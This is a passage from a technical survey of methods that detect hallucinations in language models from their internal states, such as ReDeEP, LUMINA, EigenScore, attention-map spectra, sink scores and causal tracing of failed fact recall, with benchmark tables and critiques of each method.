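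They also tried a milder intervention during generation, called AARF. When a token's hallucination score passes a threshold, AARF on RAGTruth multiplies the output of the copying heads by five and that of the selected feed-forward networks by 0.2. GPT-4o compared the answers with the unmodified model's and judged AARF's more truthful overall, though the improvement was limited.

### Results on RAGTruth and Dolly

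The table gives AUROCs from Sun and colleagues. SAPLMA, the classifier trained on hidden states, serves as the plain probe.

| Detector | RAGTruth, LLaMA-2-7B | RAGTruth, LLaMA-2-13B | RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | Dolly, LLaMA-2-7B | Dolly, LLaMA-2-13B | Dolly, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, token version | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
| ReDeEP, chunk version | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.842 | 0.735 |
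| Context score alone (chunk) | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.617 |
| Knowledge score alone (chunk) | 0.618 | 0.661 | 0.608 | 0.638 | 0.679 | 0.733 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.605 | 0.502 |

Combining the two scores always helps, although on Dolly with Llama-3-8B the gain over the knowledge score alone is negligible. The chunk version's lead over the plain probe is small on RAGTruth (0.02 to 0.04) and large on Dolly. Dolly's small size may explain some of that difference, because a method with a few settings needs fewer examples than a classifier with thousands of inputs. The RAGTruth figures pool three tasks, and Dubanowska and colleagues found that ReDeEP's pooled score largely reflects which task an answer came from.

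Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) reran the chunk version in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* and got similar results on RAGTruth, with AUROCs of 0.747 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.798 for the 13B model. On TRIVIA+, their new benchmark with much longer documents, the chunk version scored only 0.593 and 0.600. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to check each answer against its source, scored 0.766.

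TRIVIA+ is hard for ReDeEP for two reasons. The LLaMA models had to process answers that were all written by other models. ReDeEP also stores full attention matrices, which grow with the square of the text's length, and 14% to 22% of the answers did not fit in 95 GB of memory. Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5. If such failures were equally common among hallucinated and supported answers, ReDeEP's AUROC on the rest would be at most about 0.63 for the 7B model and 0.66 for the 13B model, so the memory limit would explain only part of the drop.

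### Other ways to measure the two sources

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid choosing heads and layers. To measure use of the context, they run the model on the same answer twice, once with the real documents and once with random ones, and compare its predictions for each token. If the predictions barely change, the model was probably not using the documents. Their distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy with a cosine kernel, simplifies to

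$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \sum_v P(v)\,\hat{e}_v - \sum_v Q(v)\,\hat{e}_v \right\|^2$$

where P and Q are the token probabilities with the real and random documents, and ê is a token's embedding vector scaled to length one. Swapping "Paris" for an unrelated word thus counts for more than swapping it for a close synonym.

For internal knowledge, LUMINA measures how late the model settles on its prediction:

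$$I = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\left(1 - \min(p_l/p_L,\,1)\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

Here p_l is the probability that the logit lens gives at layer l to the model's final top choice, and p_L is that choice's final probability. H is the entropy of the distribution at layer l. The numerator is large if the top choice is still improbable in late layers. LUMINA's hallucination score is half of I minus half of E, averaged over the answer.

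Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the scores behave as their names suggest. The context score was higher when the model had documents, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The internal score was higher without documents, and higher for text written from structured data than for summaries. These results fit the names, but a prediction may also settle late because a token is hard to predict, whether or not the model is recalling anything.

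They compared AUROCs with ReDeEP, SAPLMA and length-normalized entropy, which measures uncertainty in the model's output probabilities.

| Dataset and model | LUMINA | ReDeEP | SAPLMA | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, LLaMA-2-7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth, LLaMA-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.768 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG, LLaMA-2-7B | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
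| HalluRAG, LLaMA-2-13B | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.893 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.967 | 0.919 |

LUMINA uses no labelled answers, yet it beats the plain probe in five of the six comparisons. On RAGTruth with Llama-3-8B, where SAPLMA was not run, it scored about the same as ReDeEP (0.745 to 0.750). The precision and recall figures for HalluRAG imply only 79 test answers per model, with 20 hallucinations for LLaMA-2-7B, 12 for the 13B model and 10 for Mistral, so a few answers could change the ranking.

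*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's scores but uses a classifier to determine which ones matter. The study computed the scores for all 448 heads and 28 feed-forward layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained a support vector classifier on financial questions. It included every head because copying heads in Qwen, unlike those in the LLaMA models, showed no special relation to hallucination. On Qwen's own answers, the classifier's F1 was 74.7, compared with 84.4 for GPT-5 as a judge. On answers by GPT-4.1 mini, its F1 was 75.4, close to GPT-5's 76.9, with high recall (94%) but many false alarms (63% precision).

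In the second test, Qwen only read answers that GPT-4.1 mini had written, so its scores cannot show whether GPT-4.1 mini copied or recalled anything. They are better understood as a small model's reaction to text that does or doesn't match a document. Tan and colleagues did not train a plain probe on the same hidden states for comparison, so it is unclear whether the two-source scores helped.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, argue that two sources are too few. They measure how much each component raises or lowers the probability of the token the model wrote, and divide the total among seven sources:

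- the question
- the retrieved text
- earlier words of the answer
- the current token
- the feed-forward networks
- the final normalization step
- the initial embedding

These contributions can be positive or negative, unlike ReDeEP's divergence. TPA averages them separately for each part of speech, such as nouns and numerals, because heavy use of a feed-forward network is normal for a word like "of" but suspicious for a name. A classifier then takes the 126 averages as input.

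On RAGTruth, TPA scored 0.787, 0.868 and 0.821 on the three LLaMA models in the first table, ahead of ReDeEP's chunk version on each. Its Dolly comparison is unreliable because the AUROC column lists correlation coefficients for many of the older detectors, including a negative value, which is impossible for an AUROC. Compared with the Dolly AUROCs that Sun and colleagues reported for ReDeEP, TPA scores lower on LLaMA-2-7B (0.713 vs. 0.795) and the 13B model (0.816 vs. 0.842) but higher on Llama-3-8B (0.761 vs. 0.735).

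Some of TPA's signals have different meanings in closely related models. A large contribution from the final normalization step to numerals was associated with hallucination in LLaMA-2-7B but with a supported answer in LLaMA-2-13B. A classifier trained on one model could therefore misinterpret this signal when applied to the other.

Separate work also supports the feed-forward half of the hypothesis. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) compared a model's layer-by-layer predictions with and without the supplied text and found that some deep feed-forward layers overwrite information from the text with memorized answers. Correcting the hidden states at those layers made answers more faithful to their sources.

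### When the hypothesis breaks

ReDeEP and LUMINA estimate where an answer came from, which is a guide to its truth only if the documents are right. If a passage gives a false date and the model copies it, the context score should be high and the knowledge score low, so the detector would rate the answer as safe. The answer isn't a contextual hallucination, because the passage supports it, but the date is still false. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) calls this pattern compliance, in which the retrieved text determines the answer even though it conflicts with what the model would otherwise have said.

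A high hallucination score can also mislead when the stored knowledge is right and the passage is wrong. If a passage says Google was founded in 2001 and the model correctly answers 1998, the answer is likely to get a high score even though someone asking for the founding date should trust it. If the passage and the stored knowledge agree, using stored knowledge does no harm but can still raise the score. Sun and colleagues found that feed-forward networks added less to truthful answers that the model could also have given without documents than to hallucinated ones. But they did not compare those truthful answers with ones the model needed the documents to give, so the effect of already knowing the answer is unclear.

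Some answers need both the document and the model's own knowledge, for instance when the document is vague and the model has to fill in background or reason from it. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 of LUMINA's false alarms on RAGTruth, and it attributed 24% to poor documents. Many of these documents were irrelevant or too vague to answer the question, so the model either said it couldn't answer or drew on its own knowledge, and both responses looked like neglect of the source. GPT-5 attributed 64% of the missed hallucinations to summaries that were mostly faithful, in which the supported text lowered the average score.

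When no document is supplied, a detector cannot contrast supplied text with the model's stored knowledge. *RAGognizer* (2026) describes a detector trained on contextual hallucinations, though not on scores for these two sources. Its AUROC was 0.938 when the supplied text contradicted the model's stored knowledge and 0.693 when there was no text.

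## Scoring hidden states and attention maps by their eigenvalues

A detector can check whether a model gives consistent answers to a question even without a source document. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this with EigenScore, which samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states spread. EigenScore assumes that answers with the same meaning have similar hidden states, so it does not have to group the answers by meaning first, as semantic entropy does.

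### From sampled answers to a score

The model answers the question K times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. EigenScore takes one hidden state from each answer, that of the last token at the middle layer, and sets these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. It then computes a K by K covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J Z, \qquad J = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

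Multiplying by J subtracts from each hidden state the average of its own d numbers. The diagonal entries of Σ show how large each hidden state is, and an off-diagonal entry is high when the hidden states of two answers point in similar directions. The score is the average log eigenvalue of this matrix after a small constant α has gone onto its diagonal:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

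Each eigenvalue λ measures how far the hidden states spread along one of K perpendicular directions. If the answers agree, a single direction describes nearly all of them, so the other eigenvalues are close to zero and their logarithms lower the score. The score is higher when the answers disagree, because several eigenvalues are then sizeable. The constant α, which was 0.001 in the study, keeps the logarithms finite.

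Two answers are enough to see this. Suppose both hidden states have a variance of 1, so that the off-diagonal entry is simply their correlation ρ:

$$\Sigma + \alpha I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.001 & \rho \\ \rho & 1.001 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1.001 + ρ and 1.001 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation. When ρ = 0.99, they are 1.991 and 0.011, and the score is (0.689 − 4.510) / 2, or about −1.91. When ρ = 0.2, they are 1.201 and 0.801, and the score is (0.183 − 0.222) / 2, or about −0.02. The answers that disagree get the higher score, which indicates a greater risk of hallucination under EigenScore.

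The score also depends on the size of the hidden states, so two questions with equally consistent answers can get different scores. Doubling every number in the hidden states multiplies Σ by four, which adds about 1.4 to the score.

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by its link to differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with covariance Σ, it is

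$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lambda_i + \text{constant}$$

so a higher average log eigenvalue means higher entropy. The link is loose in practice. Entropy concerns how the answers scatter around their average, but J never subtracts the average answer, so one large eigenvalue mostly reflects what the answers have in common. Ten samples are also far too few to estimate a distribution over thousands of dimensions. EigenScore is better understood as a measure of disagreement that resembles entropy than as an estimate of it.

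### How well EigenScore works

Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and tested the score on the question sets CoQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Only the first two supply a passage with each question. An answer counted as correct if a separate text-embedding model rated it very similar to the reference answer. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, from the first generation of Meta's open models. Lexical similarity, a simpler measure of agreement, counts the words the sampled answers share.

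| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore had its clearest lead on the two datasets with passages. Sampling can therefore work when the prompt includes a passage, unless the model repeats the same error across samples, as it tended to on the self-contradictory passages that Hajji and colleagues used. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore and needed only one answer.

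These figures depend on how strictly the researchers defined a correct answer. On CoQA, lowering the required similarity from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced EigenScore's AUROC from 0.804 to 0.759, but EigenScore still outperformed the other scores at every threshold they tried.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best classifiers trained on internal activations reached 83.3% accuracy. EigenScore reached between 76.7% and 81.3%, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. The classifiers had the advantage of training on TruthfulQA itself, whereas EigenScore used the dataset's labels only to set its threshold.

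### When the model repeats its mistake

EigenScore cannot distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer. Suppose a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia every time. If the sampled answers are word for word the same, so are their hidden states, and the correlation is 1. In the two-answer example, the eigenvalues become 2.001 and 0.001 and the score drops to −3.11, the lowest possible with unit variances. A model that correctly answers Riyadh every time gets the same score. A model that gives the right answer in two different wordings gets a higher score, so the detector ranks its correct answer as more likely to be a hallucination than the repeated mistake.

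Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by clipping extreme activations. They noticed that a few activations in the model's second-to-last layer are unusually large or small, and suspected that these make the model overconfident. Their method stores the hidden states of 3,000 tokens and, for each position in the vector, sets limits that exclude the highest and lowest 0.2% of values. While the model writes, the method replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself.

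EigenScore is computed from the middle layer, which comes before the clipped layer, so clipping can affect the score only by changing which words the model samples. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests on two models, and raised the AUROC of lexical similarity, which uses only the text, by 0.009 to 0.018. It is unclear from these averages whether clipping exposed repeated mistakes or just made the samples more varied in general. A model that has learned Jeddah as a fact may keep repeating it no matter how its activations are clipped.

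### Spectra from a single answer

Sampling ten answers multiplies the cost of each question, so other researchers apply similar mathematics to one answer. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, use the same kind of average log eigenvalue, but with the tokens of a single text in place of the sampled answers. For a text of m tokens, their hidden score is

$$HS = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(HH^\top)$$

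where the rows of H are the tokens' hidden states at one layer. The formula is almost the same as EigenScore's, but the hypothesis behind it is different. EigenScore assumes that a model without the right answer will give several different ones. The hidden score assumes that the tokens of a false text have more widely spread hidden states than those of a true one.

D-Score, by Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, counts directions instead of averaging logarithms. It computes the singular values σ of the hidden-state matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues used by the hidden score, and counts those that are close enough to the largest:

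$$D_\tau = \#\left\{i : \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau\right\}$$

If the singular values are 10, 6, 2 and 0.5, the ratios of the largest to each are 1, 1.67, 5 and 20. With a tolerance τ of 4, the D-Score is 2. Doubling all the hidden states changes neither the ratios nor the D-Score.

Raimondi and colleagues reason that when a model processes a claim it has evidence against, it may represent both the claim and that evidence. The count rises if the evidence is strong enough and lies along new directions. This would help detect only errors that the model could in principle identify.

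D-Score's AUROC ranged from 0.629 to 0.670 on FAVA, a set of texts with factual errors marked, and from 0.573 to 0.615 on summaries from RAGTruth. It beat the hidden score with all three models on both datasets, but its results are still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. They also come from whichever layer worked best for each model, an advantage a detector in use would not have. Because the count cannot exceed the number of tokens, longer texts can score higher whether or not they contain errors.

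To test their explanation that D-Score detects errors the model recognizes, the researchers asked each model whether the FAVA texts contained hallucinations, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model failed to flag. D-Score's AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama-3-8B, on only 118 texts. It rose slightly for Vicuna-7B, from 0.639 to 0.655, and did not change for LLaMA-2-7B. Only the Llama-3-8B result clearly supports the explanation.

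A controlled experiment suggests that these scores respond to many things other than whether an answer is true. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, wrote template answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and how many times a word appears in a list. They altered the answers in specific ways and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read them. In detecting large numerical errors, the hidden score's best AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on dates and 0.53 on word counts. When they pooled the three subjects, the best AUROC fell to 0.57, because the score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

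The hidden score was good at detecting answers to the wrong question (AUROC 0.94 on the pooled set). But when an answer repeated itself with a different number each time, the AUROC was 0.03, so the score ranked nearly all of these incoherent answers as safer than the correct ones. The two-answer example suggests that this happens because repeating almost the same sentence adds hidden states that closely match earlier ones, which produces eigenvalues near zero and lowers the average.

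Yeats and colleagues corrected for differences between subjects by comparing each answer with close alternatives. They changed the number in each answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, computed the score for all six variants, and measured how many standard deviations the original answer's score lay from their average. For the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. But the model must process seven texts instead of one. The method also requires identifying which part of a text is the answer and what else it could plausibly have been, which is easy with numbers but harder with an ordinary paragraph.

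### The eigenvalues of an attention map

The attention weights of one head form a square table, with one row for each token. Take a text of three tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third row shows that the third token gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 10% to the second and 20% to itself. Every entry above the diagonal is zero because a token cannot attend to later ones. The matrix is therefore lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries and its determinant is their product.

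LLM-Check's second score, the attention score, is the log-determinant of this map divided by the number of tokens and averaged over the heads of a layer. This equals the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself. For the example it is (ln 1 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.2) / 3, or about −1.07. Attention to other tokens affects the score only by reducing the attention left for the token itself.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations have higher or lower attention scores. Yeats and colleagues describe the scores as higher, while *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* attributes the opposite finding to Sriramanan and colleagues. Later measurements of self-attention suggest that both could be right for different models.

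Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, used a different matrix, the graph Laplacian. They treated each token as a point in a network and each attention weight as a link, and suspected that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information. The Laplacian is

$$L = D - A$$

where D is a diagonal matrix. Its entry for token i is the average attention that the token gets from every token able to attend to it, including itself. A is lower triangular and D has entries only on its diagonal, so L is lower triangular too. Its eigenvalues are therefore also its diagonal entries:

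$$\lambda_i = D_{ii} - A_{ii}$$

Binkowski and colleagues pointed this out because it lets them skip a computationally heavy calculation. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals*, a later paper from the same group, added that the first term is already known as the sink score, which researchers use to find attention sinks. Each Laplacian eigenvalue is therefore a token's sink score minus its self-attention.

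In the example, three tokens can attend to the first token, so its sink score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.83. Two can attend to the second, so its score is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2, or 0.15. Only the third token can attend to the third, so its score is 0.2.

| Token | Sink score | Self-attention | Laplacian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

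The later paper numbers the tokens from 1 to T but uses T − i as the divisor, which is zero at the last token. At the first token of the example, it would give 2.5 / 2 = 1.25, which is impossible for an average of weights no larger than 1. The formula works if the numbering starts at 0. With numbering from 1, the divisor should be T − i + 1. The 2025 paper avoids the problem by dividing by the number of nonzero entries in each column, as the table does.

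The derivation weakens the idea that the eigenvalues reveal bottlenecks. Each eigenvalue depends only on the average of a single column and one diagonal entry, so it carries no information about how the links connect to one another. The first token always attends entirely to itself, because nothing comes before it, so its eigenvalue is never above zero, however strong a sink it is. In the example, the strongest sink has the lowest eigenvalue. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero.

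The features still predict errors. For each head, the detector keeps the largest eigenvalues (up to 100), then compresses the combined list to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on them. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.791 to 0.889 across six question sets. The untrained attention score was close to guessing on the same answers, at 0.493 to 0.589. Binkowski and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the log-determinants of the separate heads, which reached 0.748 to 0.842. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on individual heads, and switching to the Laplacian added 0.015 to 0.061.

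Such a classifier works only on models with the same arrangement of layers and heads. Keeping 100 eigenvalues per head also requires a text of at least 100 tokens, including the prompt.

### Topological scores

Topology studies the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as its separate pieces and loops. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) introduces TOHA, a detector that applies topology to the links between a prompt and an answer. For each attention head, TOHA subtracts every attention weight from 1 to get a distance, so strongly linked tokens are close together. It then merges the whole prompt into one point and finds the set of links with the least total distance that connects every answer token to that point, directly or through other answer tokens. That total is the head's score.

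Suppose the first token of the example is the prompt and the other two are the answer. The second token is 0.2 from the prompt, the third is 0.3 from it, and the two answer tokens are 0.9 apart. The shortest set of links joins both answer tokens directly to the prompt, for a total of 0.5. A low total should mean the answer is well grounded in the prompt. But as with the lookback ratio, attention to a sink at the start of the prompt can make an answer look well grounded when it isn't. TOHA averages the scores of the heads that best separate hallucinated from grounded answers in a small labelled set. This selection may exclude heads whose attention goes mostly to a sink.

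*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) tracks the attention map from layer to layer. The method averages the heads in each layer, keeps only the strongest weights as links, and records the layers at which each loop of linked tokens appears and disappears. It does this with zigzag persistence, a technique that allows links to vanish between layers as well as form. The method then converts the loops' lifetimes into a list of numbers, from which a classifier learns to separate hallucinated from factual texts.

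A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so following the direction of attention never leads back to a token one has left. The method finds loops only because it ignores direction. In the example map, the third token attends to the first and second, and the second attends to the first, so the method counts these three links as a loop. This makes it hard to see short-lived loops as a sign of flawed, circular reasoning, as Samaga and colleagues suggest they may be.

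On FAVA, the best version of HalluZig had an AUROC of 0.821 to 0.833 across three models, compared with 0.682 to 0.723 for LLM-Check's attention score. HalluZig learned from labelled examples and the attention score did not, so the comparison does not show that loops are a better signal than self-attention. Samaga and colleagues took the older detectors' figures from Sriramanan and colleagues' paper. The accuracy figures they report for HalluZig are all multiples of 1/92, which suggests they tested it on only 92 texts.

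### SinkProbe

If Laplacian eigenvalues are sink scores minus self-attention, a detector could use the sink scores alone. SinkProbe, the detector proposed in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, computes every token's sink score for each head, sorts the scores and keeps the k largest. A logistic regression then takes the values from all heads as input. This input doesn't include which tokens the scores belong to or where those tokens are in the text.

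The researchers tested SinkProbe with four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets, two of which consist of math problems. They compared it with six other detectors, including Lookback Lens, the Laplacian eigenvalues and topological features like TOHA's. All the detectors except the untrained attention score used the same kind of classifier. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

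SinkProbe's lead was usually small. In 21 of its 23 wins, its AUROC was less than 2% above that of the next-best detector, and the gap was often smaller than the variation between different splits of the data. On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems, SinkProbe scored 0.879 with Llama-3.1-8B, ahead of the next-best detector's 0.838, but 0.757 with Llama-3.2-3B, behind the trained log-determinants' 0.809. The researchers also reported the best of nine values of k for each dataset, which favours methods that have such a setting.

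All the competing methods also used attention, so the experiment does not test whether sink scores are better than a plain probe. It also evaluated Lookback Lens on TriviaQA, which supplies no document. With the prompt as the context, Lookback Lens scored between 0.81 and 0.87, so its ratios can predict errors even when the model has no source document to attend to.

To find out which sinks matter, the researchers trained a second version of the classifier with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. It kept 1% to 4% of the features, for example 38 of 6,720 for grade-school mathematics on Llama-3.2-3B. They take this as a sign that the signal is in a few heads. But sink scores from different heads probably overlap a good deal, and this kind of penalty tends to keep one of several similar features and discard the rest. SHAP, a different measure of importance, spread importance over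 more features, although its top-ranked features were largely the same.

The strongest sink is nearly always in the prompt, typically the marker that opens the text. Weaker sinks are more often in the answer, and performance improved noticeably as k increased from 2 to 5. The most frequent sinks are special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer formatting rather than content words, so SinkProbe may respond partly to an answer's layout.

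It may also respond to length. Few tokens can attend to a token near the end of an answer, so its sink score consists largely of self-attention. In the example, the last token has a higher sink score than the second, although no other token attends to the last one. A longer text also has more candidates for the top k. The study has no baseline that uses length alone.

The researchers propose that a hallucinating model stops spreading its attention over the input and relies instead on what it learned in training. As evidence, they measured the size of the heads' outputs. In the middle layers, the classifier's largest weights coincided with the largest differences in output size between hallucinated and correct answers, though the two did not match in every layer. The researchers state that sink scores correlate with hallucinations but do not establish that sinks cause them. They suggest changing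 how sinks form and checking whether the model then hallucinates less.

### Impaired context sharing and attention dispersion

Two studies from September 2026 try to explain hallucination by how attention spreads. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucinating models fail to share context between tokens. They began with Forman–Ricci curvature, a graph-theory measure that is low where many paths pass through one link. Curvature was lower for hallucinated answers in the last layer of all four models they studied.

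Curvature is slow to compute on long texts, so their detector uses two simpler features of each head. One is the entropy of its attention, which is high when attention is spread evenly. The other, outgoingness, adds up the attention that a pair of linked tokens gives to other tokens. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the attention it gives to others is 1 minus its self-attention, which is its diagonal entry in the attention map. By this definition, outgoingness is largely another form of the diagonal, like the earlier scores.

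A logistic regression on these features beat both the Laplacian eigenvalues and EigenScore in 13 of 16 tests, which covered two question sets, four models and two sampling temperatures. Many of the margins were under one percentage point. EigenScore, which needs no labelled answers, beat the trained Laplacian classifier in 10 of the 16 tests.

During hallucinated answers, most heads gave more self-attention in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B but less in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where their attention was also more diffuse. This difference would explain why researchers disagree about the direction of LLM-Check's attention score, and it means that no single rule about self-attention will work on all four models. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both patterns as impaired context sharing, but a hypothesis that fits opposite patterns gives little guidance about what to expect from a fifth model. They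 acknowledge that their features cannot distinguish impaired sharing from ordinary attention sinks or a lack of knowledge.

In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) measure how much the spread of attention varies across layers. At each generation step, they average the entropy of the attention heads in each layer. The dispersion is the standard deviation of these averages across layers. For example, three layers with average entropies of 1, 2 and 3 have a dispersion of about 0.82, and three layers that all average 2 have a dispersion of zero. They expect high dispersion when a model's reasoning breaks down.

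More and Pawar tested the idea on mathematical problems with two small Qwen2.5 models. Attention features had AUROCs of 0.658 to 0.699, compared with 0.582 to 0.690 for features of the output probabilities. They call dispersion an unsupervised signal, but these figures come from a classifier that they trained on labelled answers. Its inputs also included the average and maximum entropy, which both carried substantial weight, so dispersion itself may contribute little to the gain. Entropy can also rise with the length of the solution. Attention spread evenly over k tokens has an entropy of ln k, and k grows as the model writes, so the classifier may partly be detecting long solutions.

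## Detecting factual errors from failed recall

When a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, its recall of a stored fact has failed. If researchers knew the steps of recall, they could build a detector that checks whether each step worked.

### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues identified three steps in factual recall by studying facts that models got right. They used about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each of two older open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For example, in the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple", Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute.

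The first step happens at the last token of the subject, "Music". Feed-forward networks in the early layers add information about Beats Music to the hidden state there, and only part of it concerns the owner. To measure this, the researchers applied the logit lens to subjects' hidden states and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50%. Removing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward networks in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

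In the second step, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt. In the third step, attention heads in the upper layers use it to extract "Apple" from the hidden state at "Music". The researchers found this order by stopping the last token from attending to chosen tokens over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the relation had its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did.

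In the third step, the attention heads pick out an answer that doesn't yet stand out in the subject's hidden state, where the right attribute ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer, compared with 31% for the feed-forward networks.

The remaining prompts, almost a third, show no clear extraction by attention, so the three steps describe a common route but not the only one. The route also varies between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward networks matter most in GPT-style models, but attention matters more in Qwen-based models. A detector that looks for failures in particular layers may therefore need rebuilding for each family.

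### Two places where recall fails

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, applied the same account to wrong answers. The first step failed when a model with too little information about Orica, an Australian company, produced "January" instead of "Australia". Given "Toulouse is the twin city of", a model produced "Paris" instead of a real twin such as Atlanta or Bologna. It had retrieved information about Toulouse but selected the wrong item, so the third step failed.

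To locate such failures in Llama-2-7B-chat and two GPT models, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred its wrong answer to the true one:

$$y = \log\frac{p(\text{wrong answer})}{p(\text{true answer})}$$

They then added random noise to the input and kept the noise samples that lowered y. Finally, they ran the noisy input again with one hidden state or component output copied back from the original run. The increase in y is that component's indirect effect:

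$$IE = y_{\text{restored}} - y_{\text{noisy}}$$

Suppose y is 11.7 in the original run and 2.3 with noise. If restoring one component's output raises y to 6.3, that component's indirect effect is 4, and it contributes substantially to the error.

Effects were large in the feed-forward networks of the lower layers at the subject, and in the attention heads and feed-forward networks of the upper layers at the end of the prompt. The researchers called an error early-site if the lower half of the layers had the larger average effect and late-site otherwise. Of Llama-2's 6,097 errors on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, 32% were early-site and 68% late-site.

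The two groups also differed on measures that the researchers had not used to separate them. In late-site errors, the subject's input vector was much more similar to the wrong answer's than to the true answer's (2.03 against 0.88), as one would expect if the model fell back on a strong association such as Toulouse with Paris. In early-site errors, both similarities were low (0.85 and 0.40). Lower-layer feed-forward networks added about as much support for the true answer in late-site errors as in correct answers, but much less in early-site errors. The entropy of the model's prediction was similar in both groups (4.39 for early-site errors and 4.17 for late-site ones), so uncertainty alone would not distinguish them well.

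The noise used in the tracing method mostly damaged the model's run rather than correcting it. It lowered the average of y from 11.7 to 2.3, which still leaves the wrong answer about ten times as probable as the true one, and it was almost seven times as strong as in the earlier work that the method comes from. The indirect effects therefore show which components support the wrong answer more clearly than they show where the right one was lost. Some of the labels are also wrong. For example, the dataset gives Germany as Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace, so a model's correct answer of Russia is listed as an error.

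### A detector based on causal effects

Yu and colleagues built a detector for GPT-2 XL from indirect effects. Because the true answer is unknown when the detector runs, it measures each neuron's effect on the probability of the token the model predicted. Measuring these effects one by one would take too long, so they approximated them from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron. A logistic regression then predicts whether the answer is wrong.

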